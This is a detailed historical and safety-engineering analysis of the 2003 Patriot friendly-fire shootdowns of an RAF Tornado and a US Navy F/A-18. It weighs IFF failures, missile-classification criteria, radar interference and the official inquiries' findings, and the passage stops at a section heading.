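The aircraft was a Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710. Its pilot was Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and its navigator Flight Lieutenant David Williams, both of IX (B) Squadron, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*. It was the second of a pair of Tornados in a larger group of coalition aircraft, and was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 2348 GMT on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates appear in accounts of the case. The Board's summary gives no other clock time, so the order of events is more certain than their timing.

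Before engine start, the ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) and found it working. On re-entering Kuwaiti airspace, Main and Williams ran through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. Main then began to descend towards the base. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), which drew on a briefing by a senior defence official, gives the starting altitude as 23,000 feet.

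The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one apparently heading straight at the battery. The battery sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Both men aboard the Tornado died instantly, and neither had tried to eject.

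According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, three minutes passed between the ARM classification and the hit. The article gives no source for this figure, but it could be consistent with the Board's figure of one minute for the decision, since the three minutes would include the missile's flight. The Times reported that the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the missile hit. That implies a speed of 960 miles per hour, well above the speed of sound, which can hardly be right for a jet on its way to land. The reporter may have combined the distance with the minute that the crew had for its decision.

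If the 16-mile figure is correct, an object flying straight from that height to the radar would have been descending at about 12 degrees. The Ministry of Defence has not published the Tornado's angle of descent, its speed or the battery's position, so nobody outside the inquiry can check how directly the aircraft was heading towards the battery.

The summary does not specify the engagement mode, but it describes a crew deciding whether to engage and then launching, so an operator probably authorised the shot.

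Some accounts give the Tornado a different label. Riggs, writing three months before the official findings, called it a cruise missile but said in the same story that both lost aircraft had appeared as tactical ballistic missiles. Hawley counts the Tornado among Patriot's "ballistic missile engagements" in one sentence, although he later correctly describes the engagement as a self-defence shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile (ARM). The British inquiry, which had the best evidence, found that the Tornado was labelled an ARM. The label matters because the battery could fire at an ARM only to protect itself.

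### How a landing jet met the criteria

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar, so it descends towards the battery. A jet heading for a nearby runway also descends, and may be flying in roughly the same direction. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who formerly worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, contrasts this descent with a ballistic missile's arc, which a radar would be unlikely to confuse with level flight.

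The Board found that Patriot's criteria for identifying ARMs were "very broad" because they were based on the many different ARMs available worldwide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country's ARM arrives in a shallow glide at 250 metres per second and another's in a steep dive at 900. A single set of limits that covers both missiles, and the models in between, has to accept a wide range of speeds and angles. A descending jet can fall within that range without closely resembling any particular missile. If the enemy has only the fast, steep missile, a unit could raise the lower limits and the jet would no longer meet the criteria.

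The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". Iraq fired no ARMs at coalition ground forces during the war, and its air force never joined the fighting, according to The Times. So any ARM label that a crew took to mean an Iraqi missile was wrong. The Board's criticism doesn't depend on that hindsight, since it concerned what the coalition already knew about Iraq's weapons. But the public documents do not list the ARMs that Iraq was thought to have, so it is impossible to confirm that tighter limits would have excluded the Tornado's descent.

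Tightening the limits may also make a battery fail to recognise a real ARM. Such missiles did threaten Patriot radars. Scharre recounts that the day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 fired an ARM at another Patriot battery and knocked out its radar, though nobody was hurt.

The Board concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. This makes sense, since a pilot has to slow down and line up with the runway to land, and a missile aimed at a radar does neither. The summary does not include an estimate of how long the crew would have had to wait. If a real ARM would have reached the radar in a minute, the crew could have waited 20 seconds for the label to change and still had time to fire, but 50 seconds would have been too long.

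### The same silence counted twice

The Tornado did not answer IFF queries, and the Board was unusually definite that a Mode 4 response would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The other Tornado in the pair had working IFF, according to The Cove, and landed safely. That fits the Board's conclusion, although no public source establishes that the two aircraft flew the same descent.

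The battery's IFF query was hardly an independent check on the ARM label, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply when it classified the track as an ARM. Another query could have picked up a reply that the system had missed the first time, but it could not distinguish a missile from a friendly jet with a dead transponder, since neither would ever reply. A crew that treated the ARM symbol and the unanswered query as two pieces of evidence was therefore counting much of the same evidence twice.

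The Board rejected early rumours that the two dead airmen were to blame. Riggs reports that these rumours reached another Patriot battery, and that press accounts said the men had failed to switch on their IFF. The Board concluded that the navigator had not disabled the equipment, by accident or on purpose, and ruled out external damage. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. A crew could follow the procedures for failed IFF only if it knew about the failure. The Board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

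It is not clear when the equipment failed. The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. An RAF Regiment unit equipped with Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile, regularly checked departing aircraft and had not logged a fault, but this does not establish that the equipment was working at departure. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, Scott McCarthy's 2013 master's thesis at MIT, suggests that the unit may never have queried the aircraft, may have had a fault in its own equipment, or may have failed to record a missing reply.

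The battery had an IFF problem too. Its Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode. The Board judged that this made the accident more likely, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check that the crew lacked. Whether it would have helped depends on what had failed in the Tornado. If the fault affected only Mode 4, the aircraft might well have replied to a Mode 1 query. If the power supply to the whole IFF set had failed, which seems to be the Board's preferred explanation, the aircraft would probably not have replied in either mode, and the missing codes would have made no difference.

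Scharre writes that the battery could not have detected the Tornado's signal even if the aircraft had been sending one. That is true of Mode 1 but conflicts with the Board's finding on Mode 4, and the Board had better evidence.

### What the crew could not see, and what it had learned to do

The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence calls this autonomous operation, although the Army's 1997 manual used "autonomous" only for a battery with no contact at all. The missing equipment may also explain why the battery had no Mode 1 codes. McCarthy points out that a battery would normally receive them over the data link. Without the link, the crew would have had to get the codes from somewhere else and type them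 in.

The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have improved the crew's chances of recognising ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. McCarthy doubts that the voice relay could have supplied that view in time, because messages took too long to pass through the other battery. According to Scharre, the lieutenant in charge radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw an ARM. None did, but Scharre says this meant little because their radars may not have been in a position to see one.

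The British summary does not mention the call, but if it happened, the wording of the question mattered. Another battery could have been tracking the same object and identifying it as an aircraft, especially if it had the right IFF codes or a data feed from headquarters. Its crew could then have truthfully answered that they saw no ARM. Asking what others saw at that position would have tested the label better, though it would have taken longer to answer.

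ZG710 had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem. Those procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the area their missiles could reach, and the Board thought the Tornado might otherwise have taken a different route. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. Liaison staff worked in both headquarters, but the Board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

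The self-defence rules also let the crew fire on the basis of the ARM label. The Board concluded that the rules were "not robust enough" to stop a friendly aircraft from being classified as an ARM and then shot at. The computer made the classification, but a stronger rule could have required more evidence before a crew fired at an ARM, such as confirmation from another unit or a short wait to see whether the label changed. The Cove says the battery was under "weapons tight", but that did not protect the Tornado once its track had an ARM label.

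Waiting would have gone against the crew's training. The Board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army's investigators described Patriot's culture in nearly identical words, but this is probably not independent confirmation, because the two inquiries shared evidence. The Board described the crew as fully trained, but said the training had covered generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Times calls the crew inexperienced, and Flight International (2004) calls them newly trained. All three descriptions could be true of soldiers who had just qualified.

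Scharre adds that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an ARM, and that operators' training did not mention this. His claim is more specific than Hawley's remark about misclassified tracks, but he does not date or describe the tests. If he is right, the Army knew of a flaw that might have made this crew hesitate had they been told of it.

### What the two governments concluded

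The United States and Britain both announced their findings on 14 May 2004. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command officials said the failure of the aircraft's transponder had caused the misidentification.

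The British Board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it found a much wider range of causes. Of its eight contributory factors, five concerned Patriot: the ARM criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, autonomous operation, and IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's own IFF, the routing and control of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew. Caplin named three of the eight when he presented the findings to Parliament: the failed IFF, the wide ARM criteria and the rules of engagement.

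This contrast calls for caution because the American finding is public only as a brief news release, which may have left out other causes the investigators identified. The release reported that a British transponder had failed, but did not mention the broad criteria that led the Patriot system to label the aircraft a missile when the transponder did not respond.

Andrew Walker, the assistant deputy coroner for Oxfordshire, found that the deaths were "entirely avoidable" and blamed "glaring failures" for the anti-radiation missile label, according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*.

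The Board made 12 recommendations, and the Ministry of Defence published five. In those five, the Board asked for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people planning the use of airspace and those running operations. It also wanted the American investigating boards to receive its full report, British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on American actions, and Britain to use the report in its wider review of the war.

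The head of RAF Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure, and that the RAF examine its doctrine for liaison and airspace coordination in the combined air headquarters. Although the Board had severely criticised the ARM criteria, none of the published recommendations called for narrowing them. The inquiry may have relied on passing its findings to the Americans because it was British and the weapon was American.

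### Could the battalion have narrowed the criteria?

McCarthy analysed the accident with a method that his supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, had developed. The method treats safety as a problem of control, whereas many accident inquiries look for a chain of failures in which each one causes the next. The analyst asks which limits each level of an organisation should have placed on the level below, what information it had, and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time. Equipment that works as designed can still contribute to an accident if the limits are wrong.

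McCarthy worked upwards from the battery and the aircraft to the combined headquarters in Qatar, and at each level he found people relying on a safeguard that someone else was supposed to maintain. He thinks the Patriot crew believed Mode 4 would pick out friendly aircraft, and that the battalion may have let the battery operate without a data link for the same reason. Because the Tornado's IFF had passed its test on the ground, the aircraft's crew believed it worked. These are McCarthy's reconstructions. He cites no interviews, and his only listed sources on the shootdown are the British summary and the Defense Science Board's report.

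His most consequential claim is that soldiers could have changed the ARM criteria in the field. He says the data link normally carried information about local threats that could have been used to narrow the criteria. With the link down, the battalion could have told the crew by voice to enter tighter criteria by hand through the console's tabular displays, but it did not.

If this is right, the broad criteria were a setting that nobody had adjusted for Iraq. Responsibility would fall less on Patriot's engineers and more on the battalion and the headquarters above it. The slow radio relay would not excuse the failure to adjust them, because the battalion could have passed on the settings hours or days before the Tornado took off.

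McCarthy's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. McCarthy gives no source for it, and the British summary does not settle the question. The Board wrote of generic criteria "programmed into the Patriot computer", which could mean fixed software or values that a unit loaded at start-up. Crews did load some data that affected the air battle, but the ARM limits may not have been part of it.

He also wanted the Army to train operators to judge for themselves what a track was and to override the computer when it was wrong. That would have been more demanding than changing the settings, because an operator would have had to notice the error within a minute. A narrower criterion could have prevented this error before the crew saw anything.

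### How much the display mattered

The Board did not list the console's display among its contributory factors. It also worded its judgements about the other factors with very different degrees of confidence:

| Circumstance | The Board's judgement |
|---|---|
| A Mode 4 reply from the Tornado | Would have prevented the ARM classification and the launch |
| A delay before firing | Would probably have led to reclassification |
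| A wider view of the airspace | Would likely have helped the crew and made it more likely to recognise a friend |
| No Mode 1 codes in the battery | Increased the probability of the accident |
| Routes that allowed for the Patriot batteries | Might have sent the Tornado another way |
| Broad ARM criteria and weak rules of engagement | Contributed, with no estimate of how much |

Changing these circumstances did not require a new display. The symbol accurately showed the computer's classification, which was wrong, and it would have changed if the crew had waited and the computer had reclassified the track. The battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider view of the airspace, so a better screen could not have shown one.

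However, the display's absence from the list is only moderate evidence that it was unimportant. The Board considered and dismissed "a variety of other factors" that the Ministry of Defence does not name. The display may have been one of them, or the Board may never have examined it. The Defense Science Board later found fault with Patriot's displays, though its criticism covered the system as a whole.

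The display could still have made the broad criteria more dangerous. A symbol based on loose limits is weaker evidence of a missile than one based on tight limits, but nothing indicates that the console showed the difference. The Cove says that the officer who made the decision had no additional information and depended entirely on the system's recommendation. That is probably overstated, because the console could show a track's past path and, according to Riggs, its speed. But the crew would have had to check those pages in the same minute as they made the IFF query and any radio call, and no public source says whether anyone opened them.

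## The F/A-18 and the ballistic missile label

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot batteries kept their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently to give commanders what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. On 2 April an officer at a battalion command post ordered launchers to ready, and the system automatically fired two missiles at a track it had labelled a tactical ballistic missile (TBM). The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, in his F/A-18.

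### A pause that depended on one order

The precaution did not change how the system classified tracks, so it could still label an aircraft as a missile and prepare to shoot at it. The new safeguard was that an officer had to bring the launchers to ready before they could fire. This was crude, because the order readied the launchers without approving any particular track. Commanders got their second look at a track only if the officer checked it before giving the order.

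The officer also had to remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, where the order was in effect an order to fire. In Hawley's account, the tactical director on duty on 2 April either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. Semi-automatic mode with the launchers ready would also have provided a pause, tied to a specific target. But an operator would then have had to authorise every shot at a real ballistic missile within seconds, which is presumably why commanders kept automatic mode.

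Little else seems to have changed between the two shootdowns. Riggs, who had left Echo Battery by 2 April, saw no change in the rules of engagement while he was with it. Critics asked why the Army had not altered Patriot's programming or firing rules after the first loss, according to a May 2003 press report reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004). White's father, Dennis, complained that nobody had told Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. White did know the batteries were a danger. In his last email home, he described a "maze of airborne highways" that steered pilots away from them.

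### The night of 2 April

White and the pilot of a second F/A-18 were near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, heading back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Central Command put the loss at about 11.30 pm, according to AFP's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003), but Riggs puts it just after midnight.

Echo Battery had been the first Patriot unit to cross into Iraq. It was now covering the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the road to Baghdad where intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads. Its crew also had some reason to trust a ballistic missile label that night, despite the false tracks before the war. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged and nine destroyed. Patriot fired nothing more after White's death, so all nine must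 have been destroyed before it.

Central Command investigated the shootdown and released a summary in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's Information and Coordination Central (ICC), which designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that a missile was heading for them and the troops they were defending. People at both batteries and the ICC grew "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile.

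Riggs's unnamed sources describe the scene at Echo. This was probably the second battery, because in both accounts the battery that fired was also the missile's apparent target. Echo's radar showed friendly aircraft in the area. It also showed a TBM symbol for an object that several batteries were apparently tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The ICC's screens showed the same missile track and another object labelled "unknown".

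Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer in the ICC ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. Two missiles launched automatically before anyone had checked the track amplification data page, which would have shown the object's speed.

White radioed that he had seen the launches, which appeared as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles. Navy officials told his father that they reached White in less than ten seconds. Echo's screens showed the ballistic missile as destroyed, and the crew was jubilant. The F/A-18's wreckage fell into a lake west of Karbala, where searchers found White's body on 12 April.

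The accounts differ on what the order meant. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a republished report on the same summary, quotes a statement that the ICC "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles were launched. That is closer to Hawley's version, in which the director said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The Post may have compressed the two steps into one.

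Hawley's version fits less well with Central Command's statement in the summary that the ICC staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". The staff may therefore have expected to fire very soon, even if the director had not yet decided to. Central Command also found that someone had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not say which procedures or how. A required check before the order could have been the second look that commanders wanted, but this is a guess.

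### Agreement between batteries

Two batteries and a command post all concluded that the aircraft was a missile. A crew could reasonably find their agreement persuasive. Observers who agree are less likely to be wrong than a single observer, but only if their mistakes are independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery wrongly labels a passing jet as a missile once in 1,000 passes. If two batteries make mistakes independently, both will mislabel the same jet once in a million passes. But if both run the same software, and some feature of the jet's flight causes that software to misclassify it, the second battery will usually make the same mistake as the first. The chance of a double error is then close to one in 1,000, and a crew that assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of almost 1,000.

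The batteries near Karbala could have made the same error for several reasons. Their computers presumably used the same criteria to identify a ballistic missile. Their radars were also observing the same aircraft at the same time, and may have been interfering with each other. The ICC's confirmation added even less evidence of a missile, because it depended on tracks the batteries sent. When the ICC designated the first battery's report as a missile track, it was largely accepting that battery's classification.

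The data link could also have carried the first battery's conclusion to the second. Central Command reported that the second battery detected the aircraft itself, so there were probably two radar observations. It is unclear from the summary whether the second crew identified the object before or after learning of the first report. Even if the computer classified the track independently, operators who had just heard that a missile was coming would have been less inclined to question a second missile symbol.

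The system calculated launch and impact points because it had labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile, so those points were not separate evidence of a missile either. They made the error more frightening because the predicted impact point was on the crew's position.

A coded reply from White's transponder could have provided a check from outside the Patriot network. But according to the May 2003 report on the memorial page, Patriot was not designed to look for a friend-or-foe reply from a target it had identified as a missile, because missiles carry no transponders. The report gives no source for this, and the battery that shot down the Tornado did query a supposed anti-radiation missile. If Patriot treated ballistic missiles differently, the label prevented the check most likely to reveal the error.

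### A mislabelled jet or a false track

The label has two public explanations. In the first, the radar followed White's aircraft and the computer classified it as a ballistic missile. In the second, interference created a track where there was no object, and the missiles fired at that track homed in on White's aircraft.

According to Central Command's summary, batteries detected the plane and determined that it was a missile. This wording, at least, supports the first explanation. Less than two weeks after the shootdown, Central Command had also said that the battery locked on to the Hornet, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. In his 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley likewise wrote that the F/A-18 was "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile".

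None of these statements explains how the F/A-18 came to be labelled a ballistic missile. The Washington Post noted that the summary did not explain how operators had mistaken a plane's radar profile for that of a faster missile. The omission is serious because a jet flying home is much slower than a ballistic missile and does not follow its arc. The Tornado's misidentification is easier to understand, since it was descending towards the battery, as an anti-radiation missile would.

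The second explanation, which Hawley gave in 2017, is that the system reported a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battery's PAC-3 missiles use their own radar to home in on a target at the end of their flight. With no ballistic missile there, they homed in on the F/A-18, which Hawley wrote was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

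Hawley's 2017 version contradicts his 2007 sentence, which he wrote after reading the inquiry reports. The 2007 sentence is part of a brief introduction, and he may have been using the official shorthand. The 2017 version is more considered, but Hawley does not say who traced the false track to interference or how.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, the physicist who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, explains how such interference might produce a false missile track. He considers two similar radars operating in the same mode and tracking the same aircraft. A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly after the first radar's own echo, the first radar can mistake it for an echo from a more distant object, which Postol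 calls a ghost target.

His formula for the extra distance the late echo seems to have travelled is:

ΔL = cΔt + ΔR

Here c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between the two radars' pulses, and ΔR is the difference between their distances to the aircraft. The radar calculates range as if the pulse had travelled out and back, so it places the ghost half of ΔL beyond the aircraft. In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the ghost appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

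A ghost at that distance also seems higher and faster than the aircraft. Suppose a jet is 10 kilometres up, 20 kilometres from the radar in a straight line, and crossing its view at 255 metres per second. The ghost is in the same direction but 35 kilometres away, which puts it 17.5 kilometres up. To stay in line with the jet, it has to move 35/20 times as fast, or about 446 metres per second, so it seems supersonic even though the jet is not. As the jet moves away, the ghost begins to lose height. Postol's chart shows an aircraft at 0.85 times the speed of sound producing a ghost whose height, speed and rate of descent are close to those of an Al Samoud or Al Fatah, two of Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles.

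Interference could therefore make an ordinary flight look something like a missile's path, which is hard to account for under the first explanation. The conditions for interference also existed in Iraq. John Pike, who directs the research organisation GlobalSecurity.org, said in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. But Postol had to estimate where the batteries were, and he called his analysis a guess. He showed that a ghost could look like a missile but did not establish that this happened on 2 April.

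His geometry also makes the false-track explanation harder to accept. Each radar would show a ghost along its own line of sight. If two radars tracked the aircraft from directions 30 degrees apart, and each placed a ghost 15 kilometres beyond it, the ghosts would be almost 8 kilometres apart. It is not obvious why the crews at two batteries and the ICC would then believe they were all tracking one missile. The ICC might have merged the two tracks anyway, or the second battery might have been relying partly on the first battery's data.

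Some evidence suggests that the missile track was somehow connected with White's aircraft. Echo's screens showed the TBM destroyed when the interceptors hit the F/A-18. A ghost produced by echoes from the jet would have disappeared with the jet, and so would a mislabelled track of the jet itself. A false track unrelated to the jet would more likely have continued, unless the computer recorded a kill because of what the interceptors did.

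The two explanations may therefore be compatible. MIT Technology Review reports that Postol also thought the system might have matched false targets with real aircraft nearby. If a computer combined true and ghost echoes in a single track, a jet could seem to jump in height and speed until its track met the criteria for a missile. Central Command could then be right that the batteries had detected the plane, even if Hawley was right to blame interference. This is speculative, but it accounts for more of the evidence than either explanation alone.

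Postol and Hawley also disagree about the interceptors. Postol thinks they should have searched only a limited area, and that their large course corrections towards the jets suggest a second fault, in the homing. Hawley describes the PAC-3's search as its normal behaviour. If the ghost came from White's aircraft, both were in the same direction from the radar, so it is less surprising that interceptors fired at the ghost found the aircraft.

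### The crews that held fire

The second F/A-18 was also labelled a ballistic missile that night. On the screens at Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, its symbol suddenly changed from unknown to TBM. Riggs's sources say Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers held off while they looked more closely at the flight data. They did not fire, and the aircraft returned to its carrier.

Alpha's officers had more time because they were farther to the rear. A crew near the target might have very little. In a military timeline that Postol reproduces, an Al Samoud takes three to four minutes from launch to impact, but the actual total warning is 30 to 45 seconds. Echo's crew also saw an impact point on its own position, whereas Riggs does not report one on Alpha's.

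Alpha's officers may have been more careful, but their circumstances also made care easier. If Alpha's launchers were on standby, as the precaution required, the officers could hold fire by leaving them that way, without having to countermand the computer. For Alpha, the precaution may have worked as commanders intended.

The data Alpha's officers examined also bears on the cause. If the page showed a jet's speed, the computer had labelled an aircraft as a ballistic missile even though its current speed did not fit that label. A pure ghost would probably have shown a speed closer to a missile's, and the check would have reassured the officers instead of stopping them. Riggs reports that they waited to examine the data but does not say what it showed, so Alpha's decision is only modest evidence for the first explanation.

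The next day Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the ICC and could fire on its own authority. Its air battle commanders did nothing, because they no longer trusted the system. According to Riggs's sources, they believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

In about a day, Echo had gone from firing on one missile label to ignoring 15. The equipment was the same, but Echo's soldiers now knew that a convincing TBM symbol could mean a friendly jet. Fifteen simultaneous missiles were also less believable than one, especially since Patriot crews engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles only nine times in the whole war.

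Ignoring the labels was still risky. If one of the 15 had been correct, Echo would have let a missile through, and the troops it was protecting might have been harmed. The crew had no reliable way to tell true labels from false ones, so it could only trust the system or disregard it. The choice soon mattered much less, because the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval.

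### Missing recordings and a proposed reprimand

The battalion's electronic data recorders should have settled much of this, but Riggs reports that none was working. His team had often heard soldiers complain that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. Without recordings, investigators could not replay the tracks to see whether the missile symbol had followed White's aircraft or a point beyond it, or what speed the computer had calculated. Anyone who later blamed interference must have relied on other evidence, such as tests, simulations or the crews' memories.

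Riggs is the only public source for the symbol's appearance, the unread data page, Alpha's decision and the 15 tracks. He had left Echo by then, and his unnamed sources may have wanted to protect the soldiers involved. He also got the Tornado's label wrong. But later accounts support the main part of his story. Ten months after his report, Central Command confirmed the agreement between batteries, the ICC's role and the two missiles. In 2017 Hawley confirmed that an order to ready the launchers had set off an automatic engagement.

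An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch, because it thought there was enough evidence by then to justify stopping it. Hawley considers that judgement a clear case of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews did what their training, their commanders and the prevailing beliefs about Patriot had taught them to do.

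The timing supports Hawley. If the missiles took less than ten seconds to reach White, the director had no longer than that to notice the unintended launch, decide that the label was wrong and order the missiles destroyed. The board's case might be stronger if the conflicting evidence was already on his screen, but Hawley does not describe that evidence. A better criticism would be that the director gave the order that led to the launch without establishing what it would do, although the commanders who set up the standby arrangement share the blame for that.

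The director was apparently not punished. Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". She said the findings had taken more than 20 months to appear because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of them. She did not know the outcome of the review.

The pilot's father, Dennis White, who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, did not want the soldiers punished. The pilot's widow, Akiko White, sued Raytheon. Her claims included negligence in Patriot's design and manufacture, according to federal judge Stearns's *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2008).

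## What the Army and the Defense Science Board found

Between 2003 and 2007, three official groups looked beyond the individual shootdowns to problems with Patriot as a whole. An Army board of inquiry investigated both losses, a Defense Science Board task force reviewed the system's performance in the war, and human-factors researchers at the Army Research Laboratory studied how crews worked with it. The Army board's report and the task force's full report remain classified. The task force's three-page summary is public, and John Hawley quoted a few lines from the classified reports in his papers for the laboratory.

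### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army's Patriot programme office, Raytheon, and Army and Air Force investigators. It judged Patriot's defence against missiles "a substantial success". It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire losses, which is consistent with Riggs's report that the battalion's data recorders were not working. The task force still identified three shortfalls.

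One problem the task force identified was Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. It was "puzzled" that years of poor results in exercises had never led to a lasting fix, and it also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Mode 4 problem fits the Tornado loss, since the RAF Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented it. It fits the F/A-18 loss less well, because no inquiry has published a finding that White's IFF failed, and Patriot may never have queried a track that it had labelled a ballistic missile.

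Another was crews' poor situational awareness, or grasp of what was flying around them. People tended to assume that Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships shared data and agreed on which tracks were the same object. The task force wrote that the links and the ability to match tracks "are simply not there", so a battery could be "very much alone". Army officers had already complained of this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing that called communications "a choke point" and asked for a way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. The air defence school's paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* says nobody had emphasised connecting Patriot to the joint data network in Kuwait.

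The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, so better communications might have helped it. But near Karbala, two batteries and their command post were in contact and all mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. More links among Patriot units could have spread that error further. A link to a different kind of sensor, such as an AWACS, would have been more likely to expose it.

The remaining shortfall was Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software", which the task force thought a poor match for the war. The system ran largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust it. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light and many friendly aircraft were flying. The task force wanted operators to have more control, partly because it expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks.

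Nine missile engagements in 30 days is about one every three days, which is hardly too many for people to handle. But a short-range missile left a crew very little time, and the task force's summary does not explain how operators would use their extra control in those seconds.

### What the figures mean

The task force compared the nine engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties and gave a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1, though 41,000 divided by nine is about 4,556. The task force counted up to 62 fire units but used 60 elsewhere, while the U.S. Army counted 41 active-duty American batteries and 13 from the coalition. The task force also wrote that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It probably multiplied 41,000 sorties by 60 units to get about 2.5 million, which is an upper limit because no battery could see every flight.

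With 4,556 sorties for every missile, the computer had to classify aircraft extremely accurately for most of its missile labels to be right. Suppose it labelled all nine real missiles correctly and mislabelled one sortie in 4,556 as a missile. It would classify 99.98 percent of sorties correctly, but it would also produce nine false missile labels, half of its total.

Hawley used a different denominator. American units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. The loss rate was about one in 20,500 coalition sorties. Neither figure measures how often the computer labelled an aircraft as a missile but no crew fired on it.

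Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate an underlying rate reliably. If each had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, two in 11 would be consistent with any chance from about 2 to 52 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The 18 percent figure, though accurate for 2003, is therefore a poor forecast for another war.

### Two mentions of displays

The Defense Science Board summary mentions displays twice, once in the list of things that were a poor match for the war and once, along with software and training, in a list of things that would have to change. The task force did not identify a particular screen or describe what was wrong with it. In its closing recommendations, it called for "more operator oversight and control of major system actions" but did not mention displays.

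According to the list of briefings, a task force member, Cliff McLain, led a discussion of Patriot battle management in April 2004 that covered "software tabs, etc." The task force apparently looked at some of the pages of data behind the symbols, but its conclusions are not public. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the unclassified material was "pretty vague." Raytheon and members of the board declined interviews when the magazine tried to find out what the proposed changes meant.

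The summary is therefore evidence that the displays were unsatisfactory in some way, but not that the task force faulted them for not showing a track's history or the computer's confidence.

Hawley published two unclassified extracts from the full report. In one, the task force wanted Patriot to move away from full automation and towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", which would give operators awareness and control of engagements. In the other, it wanted training and simulators to support this approach with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Neither extract mentions better screens, though better awareness might well require them.

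### The Army board and the Patriot Vigilance project

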